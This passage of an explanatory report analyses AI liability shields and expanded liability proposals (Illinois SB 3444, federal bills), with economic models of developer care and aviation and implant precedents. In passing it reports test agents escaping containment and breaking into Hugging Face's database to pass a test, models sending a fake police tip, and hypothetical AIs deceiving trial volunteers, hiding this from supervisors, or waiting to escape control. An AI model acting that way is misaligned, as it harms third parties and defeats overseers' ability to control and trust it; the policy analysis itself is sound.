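The developer also had to have "adhered to" its protocol "prior to the release of the frontier model." On a natural reading, this requirement covers testing before release but not monitoring afterwards. So a lab might promise to monitor for misuse, dismiss the monitoring team a month after release, and keep its protection unless a court found the dismissal reckless.

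A developer did not need new documents for a model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference between that model and one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify for the shield by accepting the European Union's safety requirements, or by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models and publish information about the results. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in 2024 to let a federal institute test their models, though the terms might not have matched the bill's. Complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework also counted as compliance in Illinois. California already required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, so the biggest labs might have got the Illinois protection without doing anything new.

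That seems very little to require in exchange for protection against billions of dollars in damages. The bill prohibited false statements when certifying a federal agreement to the state's attorney general, but set no penalty for them.

### What "intentionally or recklessly" removes

The fault clause reduced developers' potential liability more than the documents did. A developer that met the conditions could owe damages for a critical harm only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. This limit applied under every legal theory, including negligence and product liability.

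The bill did not define "recklessly." Illinois criminal law applies the word to someone who consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and a court would probably have started from a similar definition. Suppose Alder, the invented lab with the flawed model, carelessly forgets to run a standard test for help with biological weapons. After a deadly attack, the victims could ordinarily sue, but under SB 3444 they could not unless the omission also broke Alder's published protocol. If Alder runs the test, sees the model fail and releases it anyway, a court could well find that reckless, in which case Alder would lose its protection.

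The hard cases are the ones between these extremes. Perhaps two engineers warned that the test was inadequate, and a manager decided after a short meeting that it was good enough. The victims would have to show what the manager knew and thought when approving it. Most of the evidence would be in Alder's internal messages, and Alder's lawyers would say that reasonable people disagreed. Under ordinary negligence, the victims could win by showing that a careful lab would have run a better test, whatever the manager believed.

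The Act would have stopped applying if the federal government adopted a law or regulations with overlapping requirements for frontier developers. So a federal law that required labs to publish safety plans but did not address lawsuits would have ended the Illinois shield without replacing it. The bill did not specify what would happen if a victim was injured before the federal law passed and sued afterwards.

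An Illinois statute would also have had limited reach. If an attack killed people in Ohio, their families might be able to sue there under Ohio law, and the labs would then need similar laws in other states, or a federal one, to be shielded from such suits.

### OpenAI's support and the bill's defeat

OpenAI's support for the bill is the clearest case of a frontier developer backing protection from its own victims' claims. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes this support as a notable shift, since the company had until then mostly resisted restrictive bills and critics found this one unusually permissive.

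The bill stalled despite this support. According to the Illinois General Assembly's official history, *SB3444* (2026), the Senate extended the committee deadline three times, with no recorded committee vote. On May 22 it sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee, and bills sent back there rarely return.

Illinois lawmakers passed a different bill, SB 315, which requires frontier developers to publish safety information, report serious incidents and, from 2028, pay for an outside audit every year. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, it applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and was awaiting the governor's signature in June. SB 315 requires much more of developers than SB 3444 did and offers them no immunity.

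SB 315 contains no private right of action, so victims cannot sue a developer for violating it. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the same is true of the frontier AI laws in California and New York, which only each state's attorney general can enforce. The lack of a private right of action is not a liability shield, because victims can still sue for negligence, as they could before these laws existed. In such a suit, a lawyer may be able to use a developer's breach of its own published plan as evidence of carelessness.

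Another Illinois senator, Rachel Ventura, took the opposite approach the day after SB 3444 appeared. Her bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would set rules for product liability suits against AI developers over defective designs, poor warnings and broken warranties. It would also treat a business that substantially altered an AI system as its developer.

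### Certificates and model cards

While SB 3444 let developers judge themselves, California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have had state-approved private organizations certify developers' safety practices. Certified developers would have received protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

This is a more demanding safe harbor, because a certifier can refuse. It could also update its tests faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But developers would choose and pay their certifiers, and a certifier that refused too often might lose customers to a more lenient one. Before 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. The state could revoke a lenient certifier's approval, but only if officials could tell a bad certificate from a good one, and their difficulty in doing so was one reason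 for using private certifiers.

A certificate can also give a company less protection than immunity. A federal bill on consumer AI agents, S. 5051, would create only a "rebuttable presumption" that a certified company had complied with the bill's rules, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The other side could still prove that the company hadn't complied. Such presumptions determine who has to produce the evidence, which matters a lot when the company holds most of it.

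Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, another federal bill, is a safe harbor that would grant immunity and enforce it through preemption. It would protect AI developers when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, makes an error while using their product for a client. According to PYMNTS, a developer qualifies only if it has published key design specifications and a model card, which describes what a model can do and where it fails. The text on Congress.wiki would preempt state claims against qualifying developers, with exceptions for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and uses outside professional work.

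The RISE Act's logic is easier to defend than that of SB 3444. Suppose an AI product misreads a scan and a patient doesn't get treatment in time. She may still have a claim against her doctor, who had the model card, was trained to read scans, and carries insurance. Someone who breathes in a nerve agent made with an AI's help has no such professional between her and the developer. But the case for the RISE Act weakens as models improve, because a doctor who can no longer spot the product's mistakes is a poor check on them, even with a good model card.

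### Proposals that widen liability

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would make developers owe more, mostly by removing the need to prove carelessness.

On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Members of Congress circulate discussion drafts for comment before introducing a bill. The draft concerns AI agents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report* (2025) distinguishes agents from other AI by their ability to act autonomously toward specific objectives.

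Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, explains that the draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, a rule known as strict liability. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. The cyclist is a third party because he or she never bought anything from the bakery or agreed to its terms.

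The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written a strict liability bill that legislatures can copy. According to the institute's 2026 summary, victims could sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering an injury, and attorneys general could seek penalties. The bill would add to negligence and product liability instead of replacing them.

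Much of the model bill deals with contracts, which can work as private liability shields. A developer's terms might say that users give up their right to sue, or that they must take any dispute to a private arbitrator. The terms might also make business customers pay any damages the developer owes. The model bill would forbid all three. If a legislature imposed strict liability without rules like these, developers could quickly use contracts to shift much of the cost onto their customers.

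A narrower bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Stanciuc adds that a developer would be liable if it had failed to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking skills. This is closer to negligence than to strict liability, because a developer that had set reasonable limits would have a defense. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin, would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*.

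A March 2026 draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims, and would cover financial, reputational and psychological harm as well as physical injury. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability* notes that the draft also includes joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole award from any one of the companies at fault. If a small business and OpenAI were both to blame for a $10 million loss and the business had only $50,000, OpenAI would have to cover the rest. The draft would also preempt some state law, so preemption in a bill's summary does not by itself show that victims would lose anything.

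### What the main federal bills do to lawsuits

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, has no liability shield for developers. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, hire auditors and report serious incidents. The very largest would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a federally licensed private body that would judge whether the developer was keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

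The bill does shield those verifiers. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by the verifier's willful misconduct. A plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. A verifier that had met its obligations and followed the government's rules would not be liable as a matter of law.

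The exception does not cover property damage. Suppose a verifier takes a bribe to approve a model, which then destroys $5 billion of property without physically hurting anyone. The verifier could lose its license, but the property owners could not sue it.

The argument for such broad protection is that nobody would agree to be a verifier without it. A verifier earning a few million dollars a year in fees cannot accept liability for a billion-dollar disaster, and no insurer is likely to accept it either. But with this immunity, the threat of losing their license would be the main thing keeping verifiers honest, so their honesty would depend heavily on how readily the Commerce Department revoked licenses.

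Developers would remain liable, and the verifiers' work might make them easier to sue. If a verifier recommends a fix, the developer ignores it, and the predicted accident happens, the developer will struggle to convince a jury that it took reasonable care. A favorable assessment would help the developer show that it did. The bill does not specify how much weight courts should give either kind of evidence.

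Its preemption clause is also fairly narrow. States could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The bill expressly preserves laws of general application that do not target AI developers, which include ordinary negligence and product liability law. A state statute modeled on the Future of Life Institute's bill would target developers, so that exception would not cover it. A lab's lawyers would surely argue that the statute is preempted, but it would probably survive because paying damages is not disclosure, auditing or reporting.

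An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan, dated June, went further and would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Mollenkamp says Trahan faced significant pushback over the preemption. In 2025, Congress considered a still broader moratorium covering state rules on AI systems' liability as well as their design and documentation, but the Senate removed it.

The effect of the Senate's current effort is harder to predict. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. No text was public when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the talks in mid-September.

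Whether a "duty of care" helps victims depends on who can enforce it. If only a federal agency can, and the bill also overrides state tort claims, victims would be worse off than they are now. If the bill leaves tort claims alone, victims would keep them and could cite the new duty in court, where duty is the first thing a plaintiff has to prove in a negligence case. A single sentence preserving state common law claims could decide this, so it's the first thing to look for when a text appears.

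### The administration's refusal

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not become a "liability shield" for AI labs. He accused them of warning about a 10% chance of extinction while asking the government to relieve them of liability (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He said the labs can slow down "any time they want to." He also told Congress that making creators liable for what they build is the best way to guarantee safety.

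Bessent does not name a lab or a document in the remarks about a liability shield that Pringle quotes. The 10% figure came from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who gave it as a maximum and called the risk low. The request, which Bessent dated to the previous week, is harder to identify. The Illinois bill had stalled in May. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared around the right time, but Pringle describes it as a call for labs to slow down, with government help to coordinate internationally and make safety standards legally binding. Binding standards would give labs more duties, and antitrust relief would not stop victims from suing.

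Bessent's description fits OpenAI's position in Illinois much better than it fits Amodei's in September. He may have confused two companies and two kinds of legal protection.

Bessent could reasonably worry that federal standards would later protect labs from liability, even if nobody requesting the standards had asked for a shield. A lab that follows a government standard can tell a jury that it did what the government considered safe. Courts usually don't treat compliance as a complete defense, but it can be good evidence of care. If officials approve a model and it then causes a disaster, the lab will also say that the officials share the blame.

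His alternative relies on liability law that may not be strong enough. Stanciuc explains that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an AI agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, and that current law might leave nobody liable. That gap isn't a liability shield, because nobody made a rule to reduce what developers owe, but it can have the same effect on victims.

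### Leniency for firms that report

In late September, President Trump created an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing, the task force told companies to report incidents immediately and repair any harm. It said it would not tolerate delay, but did not say what the consequences would be.

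Its advice had changed five weeks later, when officials at a White House meeting on November 12 urged agencies to limit regulatory liability over cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) attributes this to an unnamed official, who said the old standards for taking action might discourage companies from sharing important information.

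This was advice to regulators about their own enforcement, though some headlines called it an easing of liability. It did not change what a victim could claim, so it contradicts Bessent's refusal less directly than it seems to, but it does contradict the tone of October.

The same limit may make the advice less effective. Suppose Alder discovers that one of its agents has quietly broken into forty companies. If Alder reports this, it expects a $20 million fine and $100 million of claims from the companies. Leniency removes the fine, but the $100 million of claims still gives Alder a reason to keep quiet. The government could promise to keep the report confidential, but then the companies might never find out that they had a claim, and the promise would act as a liability shield.

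Leniency will work best for near misses, where nobody has lost anything and a company mainly has to fear the regulator. Reports of near misses are valuable because they can warn other labs before anyone is hurt.

### A test case: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the test system and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for AI developers. They did it to pass the test. Bessent said OpenAI's management was responsible for the incident.

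Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI for the cost of investigating and repairing the break-in. Full immunity would end the case at once. Under a higher fault standard, the case would depend on what OpenAI's staff knew, such as whether they had seen earlier agents try to escape and ran the test anyway without better containment. A safe harbor would protect OpenAI only if it had met the conditions. A cap of $500 million would not affect a claim for $5 million. Preemption would matter if it covered negligence claims, which are the obvious ones here.

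The actual proposals would have done less:

| Measure | Effect on Hugging Face's claim |
| --- | --- |
| SB 3444 | None, unless the damage reached $1 billion |
| RISE Act | None, since no professional was using the agents for a client |
| FRONTIER Act | None, though OpenAI would probably have had to report a loss of control within 72 hours |
| Antitrust waiver | None |
| November's advice to agencies | None, though regulators might have gone easier on OpenAI |
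| CLAIM Act draft | Probably no need to prove that OpenAI was careless |

Hugging Face's main difficulties would have come from ordinary law. It could not easily prove that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in, so the hacking statute might not help. Product liability fits poorly, because OpenAI was still testing the agents and had not sold them. The remaining option is negligence, for which Hugging Face would have to show that a careful lab would have foreseen and prevented the escape, and to overcome courts' reluctance to award damages for purely economic losses.

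If the same agents had destroyed $1.5 billion of data, the loss would probably meet SB 3444's definition of a critical harm, provided the data counted as property. No human was directing the agents, and a person who did the same thing deliberately would be committing a crime. But the bill's conditions for protection from liability refer to what a developer did before releasing a model. OpenAI could argue that it had broken no condition because it had not yet released the model. Hugging Face could reply that a developer qualifies for protection by publishing its report at release, so it cannot yet qualify for a model still in testing. The bill does not settle whether the protection covers unreleased models, although these may be a lab's most dangerous ones.

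## How liability and its removal change a developer's precautions

The threat of a lawsuit like Hugging Face's can change what a developer does before any harm occurs. Axios suggests that making companies pay may be one of the strongest incentives for preventing harm, since it gives them a financial reason to find problems before release. Economists have a standard model of how strong that incentive is.

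### What a developer spends on care

In the model, a firm adds the cost of its precautions to the damages it expects to pay, and picks the level of care with the lowest total. In the notation used for the bakery, it minimizes

*c* + *q*(1 − *s*)*H*

where *c* is the cost of care and, as before, *s* is the share of the harm *H* that the firm escapes paying for. More care lowers *q*, the chance of an accident.

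Suppose an AI model could cause an accident that costs outsiders $100 billion. Medium care might mean a few weeks of testing, and high care might add outside testers and a team that watches for misuse around the clock. The table shows invented figures in millions of dollars. The last three columns show the cost of care plus average damages for a developer that can pay in full, one with only $20 billion of assets, and one with full immunity.

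| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Average harm | Pays in full | Has $20bn | Immune |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 0 |
| Medium | 100 | 0.4% | 400 | 500 | 180 | 100 |
| High | 300 | 0.05% | 50 | 350 | 310 | 300 |

The developer that pays in full chooses high care, which is also best for society because the developer's bill includes everyone's losses. The immune developer chooses no care, which costs society $650 million more on average.

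In practice, immunity would rarely make a lab this careless. If the immune developer would also lose $20 billion worth of customers after an accident, it would choose medium care, for the same reason as the developer with $20 billion of assets.

The "pays in full" column assumes strict liability. Under negligence, a court that knew these figures would define reasonable care as high care. A developer that took high care would owe nothing, so it would spend $300 million rather than risk $500 million, and would take the same precautions as under strict liability.

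But the two rules can differ on whether the developer releases the model at all, as the economist Steven Shavell explained in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose the model would earn $320 million before the cost of care. Under negligence, the developer makes $20 million and releases it, even though outsiders lose an average of $50 million from accidents that high care fails to prevent. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for those accidents too and would lose $30 million on average, so it wouldn't release the model.

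Courts also don't know these figures. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that negligence only pushes developers to adopt established precautions, while strict liability gives them a reason to look for new ones. This difference matters more for AI than for vans, since nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

### Developers that cannot pay

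A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it would owe, because the unpaid part does not deter it. The developer with $20 billion treats a $100 billion accident as a $20 billion one and settles for medium care. With less than about $17 billion, it would take no care at all. It picks high care only if its assets, *A*, are large enough that the fall in expected damages covers the extra $200 million:

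(0.4% − 0.05%) × *A* ≥ $0.2 billion, so *A* ≥ $57 billion

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell showed that firms without enough assets to pay for the harm they might cause take on too much risky business. They also have too little reason to buy liability insurance, because they would be paying to cover losses that would otherwise fall mostly on their victims. This is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory.

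Anthropic is well above the $57 billion line, but its shareholders would still bear at most $1.5 trillion of a $5 trillion disaster. Suppose a model carries a 0.05% risk of causing such a disaster, and a further $1 billion precaution would reduce the risk to 0.01%. On average, the precaution would prevent $2 billion of harm, so it is worth taking, but it would save the shareholders at most $0.6 billion, so they would rather not pay for it.

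Disasters on that scale can fall far short of extinction. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, gives the example of an accident that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, the damages would be $10 trillion. The victims would probably not get even $1.5 trillion from Anthropic, because much of its market value is expected future profit, which could vanish the day after the disaster.

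A proposal in Lawfare would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them cannot pay. Suppose five labs have $20 billion each, and the other four must cover any damages the fifth cannot. If the fifth moves from medium to high care, the others save $280 million on average, while the switch costs the fifth only $130 million. The others could pay it to be careful and still save money. They might prefer to demand shared safety rules, although antitrust law could make that difficult. The guarantee would also be weakest when victims needed it most, because a terrible AI accident could sharply reduce the value of all five labs at once.

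A government could instead require a high level of care. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) argues that liability works better when firms know more about the risks than officials do, and that regulation works better when firms could not pay for the harm or could escape being sued. Frontier developers fit both descriptions, which helps explain why scholars disagree so much about them.

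Weil wants liability to play the central role. He was responding to an article in which Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung treated it mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrived. Weil thinks officials are badly placed to write detailed rules for technology that the labs understand better. But regulation and liability can each make up for the other's weaknesses. A rule requiring high care would bind the developer with $20 billion. If officials mistakenly required only medium care, a richer developer that still faced full liability would choose high care anyway.

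### A shield for audited care

Suppose the government offers immunity, but only to developers whose auditors confirm that they took high care. High care now costs $300 million and removes all liability. A developer prefers it to medium care if

$0.3 billion ≤ $0.1 billion + 0.4% × *A*, so *A* ≥ $50 billion

The shield therefore lowers the assets needed to induce high care from about $57 billion to $50 billion. This improvement is small, and only developers with assets between those two thresholds change their level of care. A developer with $20 billion still chooses medium care. One with $100 billion would have chosen high care anyway, so the shield saves it $50 million on average and victims receive that much less.

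A negligence rule would have the same effect as the audited shield if courts applied it perfectly, because a developer that had taken high care would not be liable under either. The shield is most useful if courts often misjudge what reasonable care is and auditors do not.

Auditors must rarely mistake medium care for high care, because otherwise a developer can save $200 million by taking medium care and hoping to pass. With these numbers, if auditors make that mistake more than one time in eight, the threshold rises above $57 billion, so the shield does more harm than good. Under SB 3444 in Illinois, a developer could have qualified for the shield with medium care or less, provided it was not reckless.

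### The case for shields

A model may help people who never pay for it, such as patients who benefit from research that scientists do with it. Suppose the hypothetical model, which earns $320 million before the cost of precautions, also brings these people $500 million in benefits. Under full strict liability, its developer would lose $30 million by releasing it and so would keep it off the market, which would be a waste. The table compares some remedies, again in millions of dollars.

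| Policy | Developer's choice | Developer's profit | Gain to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full liability | No release | 0 | 0 |
| Full immunity | Release with no care | +320 | −180 |
| Immunity for audited high care | Release with high care | +20 | +470 |
| Full liability and a $50m subsidy | Release with high care | +20 | +470 |

Full immunity leads the developer to release the model, but it also raises the cost of accidents above the model's value. The audited shield and the subsidy work equally well here, but victims pay for the shield, while taxpayers pay for the subsidy. Weil prefers grants, tax credits or prizes for the kinds of AI that benefit people other than the developer and its customers.

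Supporters of shields can correctly reply that officials are not very good at finding those benefits and that Congress may not approve the money. But a shield is worse targeted than almost any grant, because its value to a developer is the damages the developer would otherwise have paid. If two models bring the same benefits and one is ten times as dangerous, full immunity gives ten times as much help to the developer of the more dangerous one, even before either developer changes its precautions.

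Liability may also make people too careful. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan, 1996) studied elderly American heart patients and found that limits on malpractice liability cut hospital spending by 5–9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Some of the care doctors had been ordering apparently protected them from lawsuits more than it helped patients.

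A lab has more reason than a doctor to avoid that kind of waste, because it pays for its own tests and loses sales during any delay, while an insurer or a government program usually pays for a doctor's extra test. A lab will still overspend if courts make it pay for more harm than it causes. Suppose another precaution costs $60 million and reduces the risk of the $100 billion accident from 0.05% to 0.01%. It prevents only $40 million of harm on average, but a lab that expected juries to award double damages would buy it, wasting $20 million. That loss is small compared with the $650 million wasted under full immunity in the first example. It would be larger if fear of juries kept a very useful model off the market.

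Juries can be unpredictable as well as generous. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the uncertainty of American tort law in the 1980s left makers of vaccines and aircraft, among many others, unable to afford insurance or sometimes to get any. It adds that nearly all tort cases are dismissed or settled, so courts set few precedents to guide others. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* warns that judges without technical expertise could steer AI development in unintended ways.

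In the model, a rich developer that cares only about average damages takes the same precautions whether a jury is certain to award $100 billion for a $100 billion harm or equally likely to award $50 billion or $150 billion. But insurers charge more when awards are unpredictable, or refuse to sell coverage. Weil argues that strict liability would reduce the unpredictability, because juries would no longer have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. They would still have to decide whether the AI model caused the harm, which may be just as hard if a terrorist also used a textbook. A cap on damages would address the fear of ruin while preserving some deterrence.

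Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, fears that fragmented state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage, according to *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025). But a developer can sell one model in all fifty states and take the care that the total expected damages justify. This approach fails only if one state requires something that another forbids. Smaller developers are also more likely to be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe, so exempting them would remove liability where it was already too weak.

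A better argument for a national rule is that a state's jury can award money to a local victim at the expense of a company elsewhere, while any resulting slowdown in AI development hurts the whole country. A state with many labs has the opposite incentive, to protect them at the expense of victims elsewhere. Congress could address both problems by replacing the state claims with a single federal one.

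Finally, a company that fears lawsuits may not report its accidents. Leniency from regulators does little to change this, as the example of Alder and the forty companies showed, but a law can keep accident reports out of lawsuits while leaving the company liable. American law does this for the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages. People hurt in a plane crash can still sue, but they have to prove their case with other evidence. Under a similar rule for AI, victims would find this harder than plane passengers do, because most of the other evidence would be inside the lab.

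Liability can also encourage a lab to keep good records. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough safety documentation reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers, who can use it to show that they took care. That seems right for a lab whose records would help its defense. But if a lab's engineers keep warning that a test is inadequate, the lab may decide that they should stop putting those warnings in writing.

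### Weil on agents and near misses

*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026), an October article in Just Security, calls for three changes to hold AI companies responsible for the conduct of their systems and for catastrophic risks. A bakery is liable for its delivery driver's carelessness, but an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort, so there is no tort for the law to attribute to the company behind it. The victim must instead show that the developer or the user was careless, or that the product was defective. If everyone was careful and the agent still broke into a bank, the bank may bear the loss.

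Eastland adds that both the developer and the business using an agent shape its behavior, and that courts have few precedents for dividing the blame. For the worst cases, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model bill under which a frontier developer could never defend itself by arguing that its AI model "acted on its own." The bill would impose strict liability for events including those that kill at least 100 people or destroy at least $1 billion of property. SB 3444 would have protected developers from negligence claims over much the same events.

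Even strict liability does little to deter a company that cannot pay damages. Weil's best-known proposal is that courts should charge developers, while they still have money, for disasters their systems could have caused.

Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It has trouble finding volunteers honestly, so it tricks and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, so the ordinary damages are $10 million. But the case also reveals that the company deployed a system that would deceive people. If the jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected harm from that risk was $2 billion. Weil would divide this among the 100 victims, adding punitive damages of $20 million for each.

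The $2 billion is enough only if every such deployment leads to a lawsuit. If one in ten does, the award has to be $20 billion for the company to pay an average of $2 billion per deployment.

The same idea could change the behavior of the invented developer with $20 billion. Suppose near misses are ten times as common as disasters at every level of care, so their chances are 10% with no care, 4% with medium care and 0.5% with high care. A $10 billion award for each near miss would then cost the developer an average of $1 billion, $400 million or $50 million. These costs equal the average harm from the disaster at each level of care, and the developer could afford the award, so it would pick high care. But if near misses were no more common than disasters, the award would have to be $100 billion, which the developer could not pay, so it would go back to medium care.

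American courts would not accept this easily. They usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards far above nine times the ordinary damages would satisfy the constitutional guarantee of due process. The multiple in the clinical trial case is 200. Weil replies that state courts or legislatures could drop the recklessness requirement, and that some precedents support high multiples. A legislature that changed its state's tort law would still be bound by the Supreme Court's ruling on due process.

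*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) also argues that small harms that are good evidence of catastrophic risk might be hard to find, and that the awards would give developers a noisy signal of what to fix. Weil accepts that the risk is hard to estimate, but points out that a regulator deciding how strict to be has to estimate it too, and earlier, without a jury's knowledge of how a particular system failed.

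That answer is fair for a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, but less convincing for extinction. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a harm of $80 quadrillion. A jury that put the chance at one in 100,000 would have to award $800 billion, and one that put it at one in a million would award $80 billion. No expert can tell from a botched clinical trial which of those two probabilities is right, yet the choice between them could decide whether the company survives.

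Near misses might also be the wrong thing to look for. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* contrasts a system that reveals its bad intentions early with one that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. The second system is more dangerous and may never lead to a lawsuit. A developer could also respond to the awards by training away small, visible misbehavior, which would remove the warning but leave the danger. Weil concedes that his proposal works badly if warning shots are rare, or if the cheapest way to prevent small harms does little to prevent large ones.

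No one could sue a developer for causing human extinction, because no victims or courts would remain. Granting immunity for extinction or imposing strict liability for it would therefore not change a developer's incentives. The people who run the developer have a strong personal reason for care because they would die too, but they would bear only a tiny share of the loss. Liability can reduce the risk of extinction only by making developers pay for something that happens earlier. Otherwise, a government has to rely on rules that apply before the disaster.

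### Small aircraft after 1994

In 1994, Congress removed some of an industry's liability in a way that economists could study. The General Aviation Revitalization Act barred product liability claims against the makers of small aircraft and their parts more than 18 years after delivery. It covered planes with fewer than 20 seats that were not in scheduled passenger service. Manufacturers faced as many as 900 lawsuits a year in the early 1980s, some over planes that were decades old, and about 80 a year by 2001.

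Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit as a natural experiment. When a plane turns 18, its owner loses the right to sue the manufacturer, which by then can change almost nothing about how it built the plane. Any sudden change in accidents at that age should therefore come from owners and pilots.

The two economists combined accident reports with the federal aircraft registry from 1982 to 2003. They drew a sample of 20,000 planes, half of which had been in an accident, and weighted it to match the whole fleet. They compared planes over and under 18 years old, before and after the law, allowing for model, year of manufacture, and how risk changes with age.

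In the study's preferred estimate, removing the right to sue cut a plane's yearly chance of an accident by about 11%, from a base of 0.74%. A separate test on planes that turned 18 after the law had passed gave almost the same figure. A placebo test that treated the law as if Congress had passed it in 1987 found no effect, as expected. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes suggested a 15% fall, but the result was not statistically significant. Tabarrok later put the reduction at about 13.6% in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

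Owners and pilots seem to have become more careful once they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. They kept about 5% fewer of the affected planes in active use and flew much less at night, when accidents are more often fatal. They were also more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Removing liability therefore reduced moral hazard on the victims' side.

The result supports a liability shield where the people at risk can protect themselves and the developer can no longer protect them. A business that lets an AI agent handle its payments is somewhat like a pilot because it can limit what the agent may do, whereas the victims of a terrorist attack planned with a model's help could not limit what the model did. The result does not show that manufacturers stay careful without liability, because the study deliberately held their care fixed.

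A lab can also usually change or withdraw its model, unlike a company that built a plane in 1976. The closest AI equivalent to the old plane is a model that anyone can download, because its developer cannot recall it. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, strict liability for foreseeable catastrophic uses of such models would end five years after release, so even supporters of broad liability see some value in a time limit.

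The years before 1994 offer a better argument for shields. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that the aircraft industry's liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and attributes a 90% fall in sales of new aircraft to this rise. Owners kept flying old planes, and the older fleet raised the accident rate by an estimated 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to homebuilt planes, which were even more dangerous. Liability probably wasn't the only cause, because the recession and high interest rates of the early 1980s also hurt sales, but it's plausible that liability costs led to more accidents by reducing sales of new planes.

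The comparison with aviation applies only partly to AI. New planes were safer than the ones they replaced, while a new frontier model may be more dangerous than the old one because it can do more, so delaying its release could reduce the risk. The switch to homebuilt planes is a closer parallel. If liability made the big labs' models expensive, some customers would switch to free ones whose developers they could never find or sue.

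### Medical implants and vaccines

Around 1990, a small company's jaw implants failed in large numbers and the company went bankrupt. The patients instead sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won most of the cases, but defending them cost far more than the business was worth, and large suppliers became reluctant to sell materials for implants.

Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, measured how this jump in the suppliers' liability risk affected new inventions by comparing the change in innovation in medical implants with the change elsewhere. Innovation in implants fell by a large amount because the suppliers feared liability, but the suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not change significantly.

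*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later paper by Galasso and Luo, matched lawsuits against leading medical device firms with the products those firms launched. Companies, including those that had not been sued, introduced fewer new products in the categories that had attracted lawsuits. They did not cut back in other categories, and their patenting did not slow.

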